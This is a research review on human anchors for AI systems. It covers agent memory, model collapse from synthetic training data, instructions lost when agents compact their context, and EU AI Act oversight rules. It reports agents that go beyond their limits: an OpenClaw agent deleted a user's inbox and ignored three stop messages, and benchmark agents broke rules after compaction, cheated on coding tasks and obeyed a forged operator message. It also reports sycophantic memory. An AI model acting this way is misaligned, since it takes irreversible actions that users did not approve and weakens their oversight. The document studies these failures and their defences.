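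These results do not establish cause and effect. A lasting topic or a shared fiction could keep both sides producing similar messages, and the 19 people had come forward because of severe experiences. An experiment that induced delusions would be unethical, but milder ones are possible. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The effect in the title is evidence that a chatbot can change its users over time, but it does not show that the users changed the chatbot in return.

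### Recording who said what, and where it applies

Liang and colleagues propose that a note should record the task, the occasion and the person who gave permission. "The user waived confirmation for deleting these test results" records what happened, whereas "the user dislikes confirmations" is an inference. Separating records from inferences would let people see which notes are based on what they said. Protecting explicit instructions raises further problems when an agent summarises a long history.

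Better wording is unlikely to be enough, because agents misused even transcripts, which contain the full context. On tasks that involved applying a batch of reviewed decisions, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either a transcript or a note. Liang and colleagues therefore also suggest that the surrounding software ask the user before a remembered preference can justify an irreversible action. The user's answer would be a human anchor at the point where a mistake would do the most harm. They did not test either proposal.

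Bensal and colleagues tested remedies using Mem0. A warning that memories may contain misconceptions lowered sycophancy on moral dilemmas from 41.0% to 26.5%, but slightly reduced accuracy on a separate recall test. Extracting notes from the assistant's messages as well as the user's lowered sycophancy to 20.3%, and replacing the extracted notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation lowered it to 12.8%. Neither of these two changes reduced recall accuracy.

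The second of these remedies worked even though it crudely labelled the assistant's messages as the user's. As a result, Mem0 often stored a misconception and its correction as a single contradictory opinion of the user's. A version that keeps the speakers apart seems more promising but remains untested. The summaries also have a weakness, in that nothing reconciles old ones with new information, and Bensal and colleagues expect them to get worse as histories grow.

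None of the four main studies tested decay. Decay could remove a passing request for kindness after a few weeks, but Liang's agents loaded their notes at the start of every session, so the notes would never decay under a rule that renews them each time they are retrieved.

Asking for confirmation also has a drawback, since users in Liang's first experiment complained about it. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) cites a study of an agent that posted in a group chat on the user's behalf. Users trusted it more, and felt more in control of their personal information, when it sought approval only for sensitive messages than when it asked about every message.

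## Models trained on the output of earlier models

Users post AI assistants' answers online, and developers collect text from the web to train new models, so the next model learns partly from what earlier ones wrote. Developers also use models to generate training data on purpose, because that costs less than paying people to produce it. Both practices create a feedback loop between generations of models.

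*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, the decline that can occur when models are trained on the output of earlier models. Rare cases disappear from the models' output first, and the output of later generations may look little like the original data. According to the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the standard remedy is to keep anchoring the training data in real human material. Researchers can calculate the effect of this anchoring in simple models.

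### A bell curve fitted to its own output

Suppose the original data are people's heights, which follow a bell curve. The model consists of two numbers, a mean and a variance. Maximum likelihood fitting sets the mean to the average of n heights and the variance to their average squared distance from that mean. The next model is fitted the same way, but only to n new heights drawn from the first model's curve.

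The fitted variance tends to be slightly too small, because a sample lies closer to its own average than to the true mean. On average,

expected next variance = (1 − 1/n) × current variance

With n = 100, the factor is 0.99 and the expected variance halves in about 69 generations. The two competing memories with a = 0.1 had the same factor, for much the same reason. Chance moves the centre of the curve a little in each generation, and the expected square of its distance from the starting point grows by the same amount as the curve's expected variance shrinks. After 69 generations, the centre is typically about 0.7 of the original standard deviation from where it started.

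Rare cases disappear first. When the variance has halved, the share of heights more than one original standard deviation from the centre of the curve has fallen from 32% to 16%. The share more than three original standard deviations away has fallen from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 45,000.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov's team proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. A few runs with very large variances keep the average from falling, while in a typical run with n = 100 the variance falls by about 1% per generation. Without the correction, it falls by about 2% per generation and halves in 34 generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs matter more than averages, since nobody can afford to train a large language model many times over.

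By the same theorem, the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that this growth comes entirely from the wandering mean, not from the loss of rare cases. Narrowing and wandering are separate failures, so a remedy for one may not fix the other.

### The 2024 experiment

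Shumailov's team also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on a set of Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, and fine-tuned the next model on those continuations. They repeated this for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. It was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles.

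Later generations lost 20 to 28 points when trained only on synthetic text, but the loss was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles. The models given original articles made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the human text.

When given an opening about medieval church towers, the first model continued with churches, and the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Over the generations, the output concentrated on text to which the original model assigned high probability, but it also began to include text that the original would never have produced. The output may have narrowed faster because the models searched for highly probable continuations instead of sampling freely.

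### Replacing data and accumulating it

In the first version of that experiment, each synthetic dataset replaced the one before. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens if developers instead keep the original data and add each new synthetic dataset to it. They worked out the answer for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of inputs to noisy measurements.

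The synthetic data come from the current fit, so they agree with it except for fresh noise. If they replace everything else, the next fit absorbs that noise in full. If they join the earlier data, they make up only 1/i of the training set in generation i, and the noise moves the fit by only 1/i as much:

replacing: new fit = old fit + noise

accumulating: new fit = old fit + noise/i

The noise is independent in each generation, so its squared effects add up. With replacement the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, which equals the number of generations. With accumulation it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's. In the middle column, generation i discards the old data but trains on a synthetic set i times the original size.

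| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

Using more data therefore slows the growth of error, but the growth stops only if the old data are kept. Pemantle's condition for urns depends on the same kind of sum. In the urn without decay, old recalls reduced the effect of each new one, and here old data reduce the effect of new data in the same way. Replacing the old data is an extreme form of decay, in which everything fades after one generation.

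As model output accumulates in the training set and no new human data arrive, the original data eventually become a tiny fraction of the set. Accumulating data this way keeps later errors small but doesn't correct early ones.

Experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained sequences of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose when each model's output replaced the earlier training data, and stayed level or fell when the output was added to that data. With replacement, error rose faster when the models favoured probable words more strongly. A model of molecular shapes also stayed roughly stable when data accumulated. But in a model of human faces, error rose slowly even with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures.

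### How much human data is enough

In practice, training sets also receive new human material, mixed with synthetic material that developers cannot reliably identify. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analysed this situation for bell curves in any number of dimensions. In their setup, all data accumulate, and the curve is fitted without distinguishing real samples from synthetic ones.

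They proved that the fit converges to the original distribution if and only if the following sum is infinite:

sum over all rounds of (real share of the new batch × the batch's share of all data so far)

Any fixed share of real data above zero is enough. With batches of equal size, the share can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. Shrinking like 1/ln(t), where t is the number of rounds, is slow enough, but shrinking like 1/√t is too fast.

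But convergence can be extremely slow. If less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the squared error of the mean falls at the same rate as with purely real data, so halving it takes about twice as many samples. At 90% synthetic it takes 32 times as many, and at 99% about 10¹⁵ times as many. Halving the error itself at 90% takes about a thousand times as many. In the two-memory model, the anchor that decided a tenth of the recalls slowed down by the same factor.

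Identifying the synthetic samples would then be very valuable. In a pool of a million samples that included contributions from batches that were 90% to 95% synthetic, discarding every synthetic sample would make the estimate as good as one from about a thousand times as many real samples. In a test with an image generator, quality improved more slowly as the synthetic share rose, as the theory predicts. At high synthetic shares, quality eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict.

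Other results are less encouraging. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that if as little as 1% of the data is synthetic, larger training sets can stop improving a model. This finding and Turgeman and Tirer's can both be right. If synthetic data carry a fixed error, even 1% of them will bias the model however large the set becomes, but in Turgeman and Tirer's loop the synthetic data improve along with the model that produces them. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) also concludes that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. No single percentage is safe in general, because safety depends on whether old data are kept, how good the synthetic data are and how long the developers can wait.

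### Whether checking can replace human data

Synthetic data often mix good and bad examples, and telling them apart can be easier than producing good ones. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 200,000 examples to compute eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix. Its answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices. The network could not pick out these accurate candidates, as the one it rated most probable was within 1% for only 19.2% of matrices.

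A new network trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the one that had produced them. With a checker that let through only accurate answers, the new network's accuracy was nearly twice as high. The checker need not be perfect. In a simple classification problem with unlimited data, training succeeds if right answers outnumber wrong ones after filtering:

(1 − p) × φ > p × ψ

Here p is the share of wrong answers, φ is the chance that the checker keeps a right one, and ψ is the chance that it keeps a wrong one. If 80% of the answers are wrong, a checker that keeps 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones is just good enough, since 0.18 exceeds 0.16. With slightly worse filtering, the classifier would learn the opposite of the truth.

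A stronger model isn't always better at selecting good output. In a test on news summaries written by Llama 2, the more capable Llama 3 did about as well as random selection, while Llama 2 did better at selecting from its own summaries. The best method compared each summary with one written by a professional, so it still relied on human material.

Over many rounds of retraining, the model takes on the checker's own errors. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear regression that a model retrained on filtered output converges to the checker's "knowledge centre", the answer that the checker's judgements imply. If that answer is wrong, early gains level off and may reverse. A stricter checker only speeds up convergence to the same point.

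One experiment with handwritten digits started from a generator trained on 500 real images. In each round, a checker trained on 60,000 real images chose the most realistic tenth of the generator's output. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. With weaker checkers, image quality stopped improving early or declined. Filtered output replaced human data in the generator's training set, but the human anchoring now came through the checker, which had learned from 120 times as many human examples as the generator started with.

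### When people choose what to keep

People can also do the filtering, for example by reposting the pictures they like. Suppose a model draws in two styles equally often and shows users two random pictures at a time, and its successor trains on the ones they choose. When the styles differ, users choose the first style 60% of the time. If p is the first style's share, then

next p = p + 0.2 × p(1 − p)

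The share of the style that most users prefer rises from 50% to 89% in ten rounds and to 99% in twenty, although four users in ten would have chosen the other style. If a tenth of each training set is fixed reference data split evenly between the two styles, the share settles at 79%. If half of each set is reference data, it settles at 55%. This anchor keeps one style from taking over, but the result is a compromise between the reference data and the users' preference.

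*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a training loop in which users' tastes drift towards what the model shows them. Without reference data, any sufficiently distinct option can take over if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model's output and the users' tastes. With enough reference data, the loop reaches the same final state from any starting point. The bound behind the proof seems to require reference data to make up more than five-sixths of the training set, although the two-style example settles with far less.

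*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that selection by people brings a model closer to their preferences when it trains on its own output, but can move it further away when models train on each other's output. As in the GPT-4o update, people choose among options that the loop determines.

### The dispute over realistic training

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that public alarm about model collapse rests largely on the unrealistic assumption that developers discard their old data after training a model. In practice, developers add to their data and improve their filters. Meta's training sets, for example, grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Schaeffer and colleagues also find eight definitions of collapse in 28 publications. Some researchers count any increase in error as collapse, while others count only error that grows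 without limit, so they can look at the same graph and disagree about whether a model has collapsed.

Another objection in the paper is that total collapse would take too long to matter. If each generation only resamples its predecessor's data, the expected number of generations before only one distinct item remains is proportional to the dataset's size multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. For internet-scale text, that would mean trillions of models.

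This argument is convincing for total collapse, but rare material can vanish much sooner. Suppose a fact appears once in the original text, and a model learns every frequency exactly. A synthetic set of the same size still has a 37% chance of leaving the fact out. If it does, and that set replaces the original, the fact is lost after one generation. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect some rare material to disappear, and consider this a more serious threat than a general breakdown.

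Accumulation doesn't describe practice exactly either. Developers filter their data and may train on only part of it, and the paper leaves open whether the human share of available text will approach zero. The evidence makes a sudden failure of large models unlikely as long as developers keep their older human data, which the paper says leading laboratories have already collected. The evidence is less reassuring for a small system that someone repeatedly fine-tunes on its own recent output.

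### What human data preserve

These results support anchoring more strongly than anything in the research on agent memory. A retained set of human data limits how far errors can build up, and a steady supply of new data can reverse them. Both effects depend on the data remaining a large enough share of the training set.

But the "true distribution" in these proofs is only the distribution of the original data. If a fifth of human texts on a subject repeat a myth, a model that matches them perfectly will repeat it a fifth of the time, and adding more human data of the same kind won't change that. In Gerstgrasser's language experiment, the original data were stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and accumulation preserved them just as the theory predicts it would preserve human text. Correcting a myth requires a different kind of anchor, such as the eigenvalue checker, which compared each answer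 with the correct solution.

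## Human instructions lost when an agent summarises its history

A human anchor can also disappear within a single task. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long-running agent eventually reaches that limit because its input includes every user message and tool result. The software around the model then usually has it summarise the history and replaces the original with the summary, a process developers call context compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "ask me before deleting anything", the agent carries on without it. The model writes its next summary from a history that no longer contains the instruction, so the instruction usually stays lost unless someone repeats it.

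### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, used an open-source agent called OpenClaw on her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her full inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the agent summarises its history, and by her account it lost her instruction at that point. It then began deleting emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Fortune), reports that she called the move to her full inbox a "rookie mistake".

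Willison (2026), a software developer who quoted Yue's post on his blog, describes screenshots in which she told the agent to stop three times, at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm, while it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended all of its processes. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes the agent's later message that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". None of her three messages was the word "stop" alone.

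Her diagnosis is plausible but unproven. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, and wondering whether she had missed one. The agent told her afterwards that it remembered the rule and had violated it, but this doesn't show that the summary had kept the rule, because the agent could read it in the question she had just asked.

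An experiment supports her explanation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and nearly the same instruction. After compaction, a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%). It did so in two of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the instruction.

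### The test of 1,323 episodes

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect on a wider range of rules. In each episode an agent received a rule, worked through a series of harmless steps and then got a request that would break the rule. For example, a company might forbid emails to outside addresses, and the user would later ask the agent to email a contract to an external lawyer. A program checked the agent's final action for the forbidden effect, so the main result did not depend on another model's judgement. The table shows how often seven models broke the rules, in per cent.

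| Model | No rule given | Rule in view | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 47 | 0 | 30 |

The 1,323 episodes cover seven conditions, including deliberate attacks and a remedy. The rise from 0% to 30% comes from comparing 189 episodes with the rule in view to 189 after compaction, or 27 per model in each condition. In a larger run with five of the models, the rise was 37 points (95% interval 31 to 43). On average, then, a rule kept only about a third of its effect after compaction. Chen also suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek broke the rules in 16 episodes after compaction and in 10 with no rule at all. That difference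 could easily be chance.

The evidence that the missing rule causes the violations is strong. GLM broke the rule 60% of the time when its summary omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. An uncompressed history of similar content also caused no violations. Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. On company rules, GLM broke the rule in 7% of episodes with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. The acting model also mattered, since viol ​rates with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted, so Chen goes too far in concluding that only the summariser matters.

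These rates do not predict how often deployed agents will break rules, because Chen forced the summaries to be very short. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety rules, such as not deleting a live database. Models often follow general safety rules without instruction, so the rules most at risk are those a model could not infer.

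### Which instructions disappear

Real sessions show a similar pattern with smaller losses. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 coding-agent sessions and extracted 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6% of requests about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The agent can often work out what it is building by rereading its files, but an instruction not to touch a folder may exist only in the conversation.

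Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses, with summaries keeping 17% of instructions on average. They mostly used smaller models and inserted instructions into long, unrelated histories, which probably made the instructions look unimportant. They also tested 126 naturally occurring constraints in coding tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6%. Firmer wording helped only a little. In the best case, marking an instruction as important raised its survival from 24% to 38%.

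Losses can accumulate over repeated summaries. If each summary independently kept a "leave this alone" instruction 63% of the time, the instruction would survive four summaries only 16% of the time. Real survival may be better, because an instruction that has reached a short summary is easier to carry into the next one. Still, violations in Chen's test rose to 78% after four rounds of summarising. Salle and colleagues also found that later summaries lost more, in long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, 0.9 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.9 from the tenth and 2.7 from the thirtieth, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints. The mix of models may explain part of that rise, since the GPT models dropped more rules than Claude Opus 4.6 and probably account for more of the late summaries.

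Task scores hardly changed in most of these runs, so a developer who watched only the scores would have missed the loss of the rules. Where agents cheated, they began before the first compaction, so losing the rules did not start the cheating.

Whether an instruction survives depends mainly on whether it stays in the agent's input. In Chen's comparison, cutting off the oldest messages, which involves no rewriting, led to more violations (38%) than summaries did (26%). Keeping the oldest message along with the recent ones led to none. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, suggests that instructions disappear because a model rewrites the history, not because the history gets shorter. It cites an experiment in which software replaced old tool results with placeholders and the agent did as well as with summaries, but that method always kept the original request.

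### Keeping the original words

Chen's remedy, Constraint Pinning, copies each rule into a protected store, leaves it out of the summarising and reinserts it word for word after every compaction. This used about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0% for all seven models. The agents still completed 99% of permitted requests, so the method did not make them overcautious. Because it relies on quoting a stated rule, it cannot protect an expectation that the user never put into words.

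Preserving a rule also requires recognising it. Wang and colleagues had a small model read every user message and list any constraints separately from the summary. The model caught 90% to 95% of them. When the agent later had to choose between a compliant and a non-compliant option, it chose the compliant one 93% to 96% of the time when it had the list and about 54% of the time when it didn't.

Some products already work partly this way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps the instructions people write in a separate file from the notes the model writes for itself. According to *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), it reloads the project's main instruction file from disk after compaction. OpenClaw's MEMORY.md file also survives compaction. After the inbox incident, the agent wrote a rule there to "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute", and extended it to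 messages, calendars and anything external, although Yue had said nothing about calendars. The rule is more durable than her chat message because it is stored in a file, but it is not a human anchor, because the agent made the generalisation itself and can edit the file.

A protected record therefore needs the person's exact words as well as the task, occasion and source that Liang and colleagues suggest recording. The source matters because a memory can keep a claim but lose the limits on how it may be used. According to the review, this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, and labelling each memory with its source's authority ended the unauthorised actions that followed.

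In an opinion article in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, a technology consultant and venture capitalist extends the idea to an agent's whole job by proposing a charter stored outside the agent's memory. If the memory conflicts with the charter, the charter would take precedence and people would treat the conflict as an early warning. The company would also set aside some of the agent's original tasks and repeatedly grade the agent on them. If the agent had drifted too far, the company would replace it with a new one, which would be given the charter and the lessons from the tests. The article argues for these measures but does not test them.

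Salle's results suggest that the held-back tests should check for lost rules as well as performance, because an agent can lose a rule and still do its original job well. Some test tasks should tempt the agent to break a rule, as Chen's final requests did. The tests should also use a copy of the agent's current memory, because Edogun and colleagues showed that searching a memory can change what it favours.

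### The SSGM framework

Lam and colleagues propose checks on everything an agent remembers, rather than only protecting single instructions. Their Stability and Safety-Governed Memory framework (SSGM) puts a layer of software between the agent and its active memory, and uses an unchangeable log of observations to correct that memory. In their example, a user likes mildly spicy food, but after several rewrites the active memory records a love of very spicy food, and the agent recommends wings with one of the hottest chillies.

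SSGM's drift measure, one minus the similarity of two embeddings, gives a vital rule no more weight than any other text. Suppose a memory holds 100 unrelated items of equal weight, and its embedding is the average of theirs. If one item disappears, the similarity is √(99/100), or 0.995, and the measured drift is 0.005. The drift is the same whether the missing item is a favourite colour or an order to ask before deleting email. A low drift score would therefore be poor evidence that the instructions had survived.

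Before an update enters the active memory, the software compares it with a set of protected core facts:

- if the update does not contradict them, the software adds it;
- if it does, the software adds nothing.

If "ask before deleting email" is a core fact, the check should block a note saying the user allows deletion without approval. But it would pass a summary that omits the instruction, because an omission doesn't contradict the core fact. The check also accepts or rejects each update as a whole, so one contradiction would keep out any correct facts in the same update. If the agent chose the core facts itself, the check would only compare the agent's new output with its old output.

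A second check, applied when the agent reads, lets an item through only if it is among the most relevant, the current user has permission to see it, and its weight under the framework's decay formula is above a threshold. The permission rule would keep one client's instruction from influencing work for another. Each item should also carry a cryptographic record that can establish where it came from, but not whether it is true or still applies.

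The decay rule is riskier for instructions. With the formula's time scale η at 30 days, its shape κ at 1 and a threshold of 0.1, an item drops out 69 days after its last retrieval. That may suit an old meeting time, but not a rule for a yearly task. Storing an instruction as a core fact does not solve this, because the framework's formulas use core facts only to check new entries and never place them in the agent's input. The instruction could block every note that contradicts it without ever reaching the agent. Pinning it would keep it in the agent's input.

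Lam and colleagues have argued for SSGM but not tested it. They predict, among other things, that drift will level off in conversations of more than 100 turns. They also expect the checks to slow the agent down, and suggest comparing memory with the log when the agent is idle. The TEPA results raise some doubt about the write check, because old advice did harm after a reversal, and a check that always favours established facts would keep that advice.

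### MemArchitect

Kumar, Ba and Pan (2026), in *MemArchitect*, built and tested a system with similar aims. It gives each memory a trust score that depends on whether the agent used it in an answer, and a chance of recall that falls with time:

R = 1/(1 + (19/9) × t/S)

Here S is the memory's stability, which grows when the agent uses the memory. A background process may delete the memory once R drops below 0.3, which takes about 1.1 times S.

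On questions about long conversations, MemArchitect averaged 69.5%, against 62.0% for its rivals. That average combines two comparisons that used different models and different rivals. MemArchitect scored much higher than SimpleMem, which compresses memories, but averaged 12.6 points less than MemOS, which keeps full logs. On questions about time, it scored 27.1%, compared with 72.0% for MemOS. Kumar and colleagues blame decay for removing facts that came up only once, such as dates. People often give standing instructions only once, too.

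MemArchitect's closest equivalent to a charter is still only planned. When two memories conflict, the system would favour the one with the higher product of source authority and recency. Suppose a user's instruction has an authority of 1 but a recency of only 0.2, and the agent's own note has an authority of 0.4 and a recency of 0.9. The note would win by 0.36 to 0.20. Under the Mint proposal, the instruction would win however old it was.

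### Amending a protected instruction

Neither rule is always right. An old instruction may still be what the user wants, or the user may have changed her mind months ago. If the charter always takes precedence, the agent will stay wrong for as long as the charter is mistaken or out of date. Sending disagreements to a person is better than any fixed rule, provided there are few enough that the person still reads them.

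Some instructions also state when they stop applying. Yue's applied only until she gave approval. A record that preserved her instruction but not her later approval would block the agent indefinitely, or leave the model to infer whether a message such as "continue" counted as approval. The record should therefore keep approvals and withdrawals in the same way as instructions, and link them to the instructions they change. If it only adds entries, it will eventually contain both an instruction and its replacement, with no indication of which applies.

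People need a way to make such changes that the agent and its sources cannot imitate. In one of Chen's tests, a message in the conversation falsely claimed to come from the operator and cancelled the pinned rule. Violations rose from 0% to 17%, and adding a notice to the rule that conversation could not override it reduced them only to 10%. A model that receives everything as text cannot reliably tell a real amendment from a forged one. Chen concludes that genuine changes must arrive by a separate route. This could be a settings page that only the user can edit.

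Even a current and authentic instruction works only if the model follows it. When Wang and colleagues restated the rule after compaction in the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Anthropic's documentation describes instruction files as context, not enforced settings, and recommends a separate program, called a hook, to block an action even if the model attempts it. VelvetShark, a maintainer of OpenClaw, advises users to restrict the agent's tools for the same reason. If Yue's agent had been able to read her inbox but not change it, it could not have deleted her email after losing the instruction. Such restrictions suit deletions and payments, which software can recognise. An instruction to be tactful with customers specifies no such definite action to block, so the model still has to interpret it.

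## The European Union's rules on feedback loops and the power to stop a system

Developers have so far mostly decided for themselves whether to restrict an agent's tools or protect its instructions. The European Union's AI Act will require safeguards against feedback loops and a way for people to stop the system. These requirements cover only systems that the Act treats as high-risk, and they don't apply yet. Article 15(4) covers systems that continue to learn after release. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, their developers must prevent possibly biased outputs from influencing later inputs, or limit that risk "as far as possible", and must address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures. Article 14 requires that people can oversee, override and interrupt a system.

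### Who must comply, and from when

Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes two routes to high-risk status. The first covers AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as machinery and medical devices. The second covers standalone systems in eight areas listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example.

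For the Annex III areas, classification depends mainly on the provider's intended purpose. A general chatbot, or an agent that tidies an inbox, will usually fall outside both groups, so Article 15(4) would not normally apply to a loop like the one behind the GPT-4o update. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that a disclaimer in the terms of service does not keep a system out if the provider's own materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 state that keeping a person in the process does not change a system's status either, and that linked agents serving a high-risk purpose count as a single system.

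Most of the duties fall on the provider, generally the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. Before release, the provider must check that the system meets the Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. For hiring tools, the provider does this without an outside body, under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The deployer, generally the organisation that uses the system, must assign competent people to oversee it. A deployer can also become a provider. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of a company that builds its own agent to sift CVs.

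These rules were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for products. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its official text, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the change mainly to late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment, which together made compliance more burdensome than expected. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated the amendment from a larger package so that it would take effect before the first deadline. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline.

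### A hiring tool that learns from recruiters

Suppose a provider sells a tool that ranks job applicants and shows recruiters a shortlist. Every month, the provider retrains the tool on whom the recruiters chose to interview. Recruiters never meet the people left off the shortlist, so their choices can't show whom the tool wrongly rejected. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, an article in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, uses a similar tool to illustrate Article 15(4).

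Some invented numbers show how this loop could drift. Assume two equally large and equally qualified groups of applicants, with 60% of the first shortlist coming from group A. Recruiters lean on the ranking, which makes the odds that an interviewee comes from group A 1.2 times the odds on the shortlist. The retrained tool then reproduces their choices in its next shortlist:

next odds of group A = 1.2 × current odds

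Group A's share rises from 60% to 79% after five rounds and to 90% after ten.

To counter this, recruiters could also assess a random sample of all applicants without seeing the ranking. These choices would come equally from both groups and would act as a human anchor. If they made up a tenth of the training data, group A's share would settle at 77%. If they made up half, it would settle at 54%. Training on them alone would bring the share to 50% but leave the tool with far less data. Article 15(4) does not specify which share is enough, but the words "as far as possible" suggest that a provider would need a good reason to stop at 77%.

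Article 15 also requires the tool's accuracy to stay consistent throughout its life, and the provider must declare how it measures accuracy. If the provider measures accuracy by how often the tool agrees with recruiters, the tool may appear to improve as recruiters come to rely on it. The A/B test of GPT-4o had the same weakness.

Under Article 14, the provider must build oversight measures into the tool or specify measures for the employer to take. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these measures must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, enable the people overseeing the tool to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its rankings, disregard or reverse them, and halt the tool in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Stopping the tool would not by itself remove what it had learned.

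The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Awareness alone may not be enough. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, knowing about sycophancy did not fully protect users from it. Similarly, a recruiter who knows about automation bias may still favour the names at the top of the list. Overrides help correct the tool only if recruiters form their own view of the applicants.

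### When learning creates a new system

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system "and its performance" are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

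The mention of performance matters for the hiring tool because a provider that documented only its plan to retrain every month would have foreseen the retraining but not a rise in group A's share from 60% to 79%. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank report, likewise concludes that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

Those limits need a fixed reference point. In the example, each of the first five retrainings raises group A's share by at most 4.3 percentage points. A provider that allowed changes of up to five points from the previous version would approve all five, although together they raise the share by 19 points. The Act's reference point is the initial conformity assessment, which avoids this problem if the provider compares each new version with it. Repeated training on user approval has the same problem when each new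 model becomes the reference for the next.

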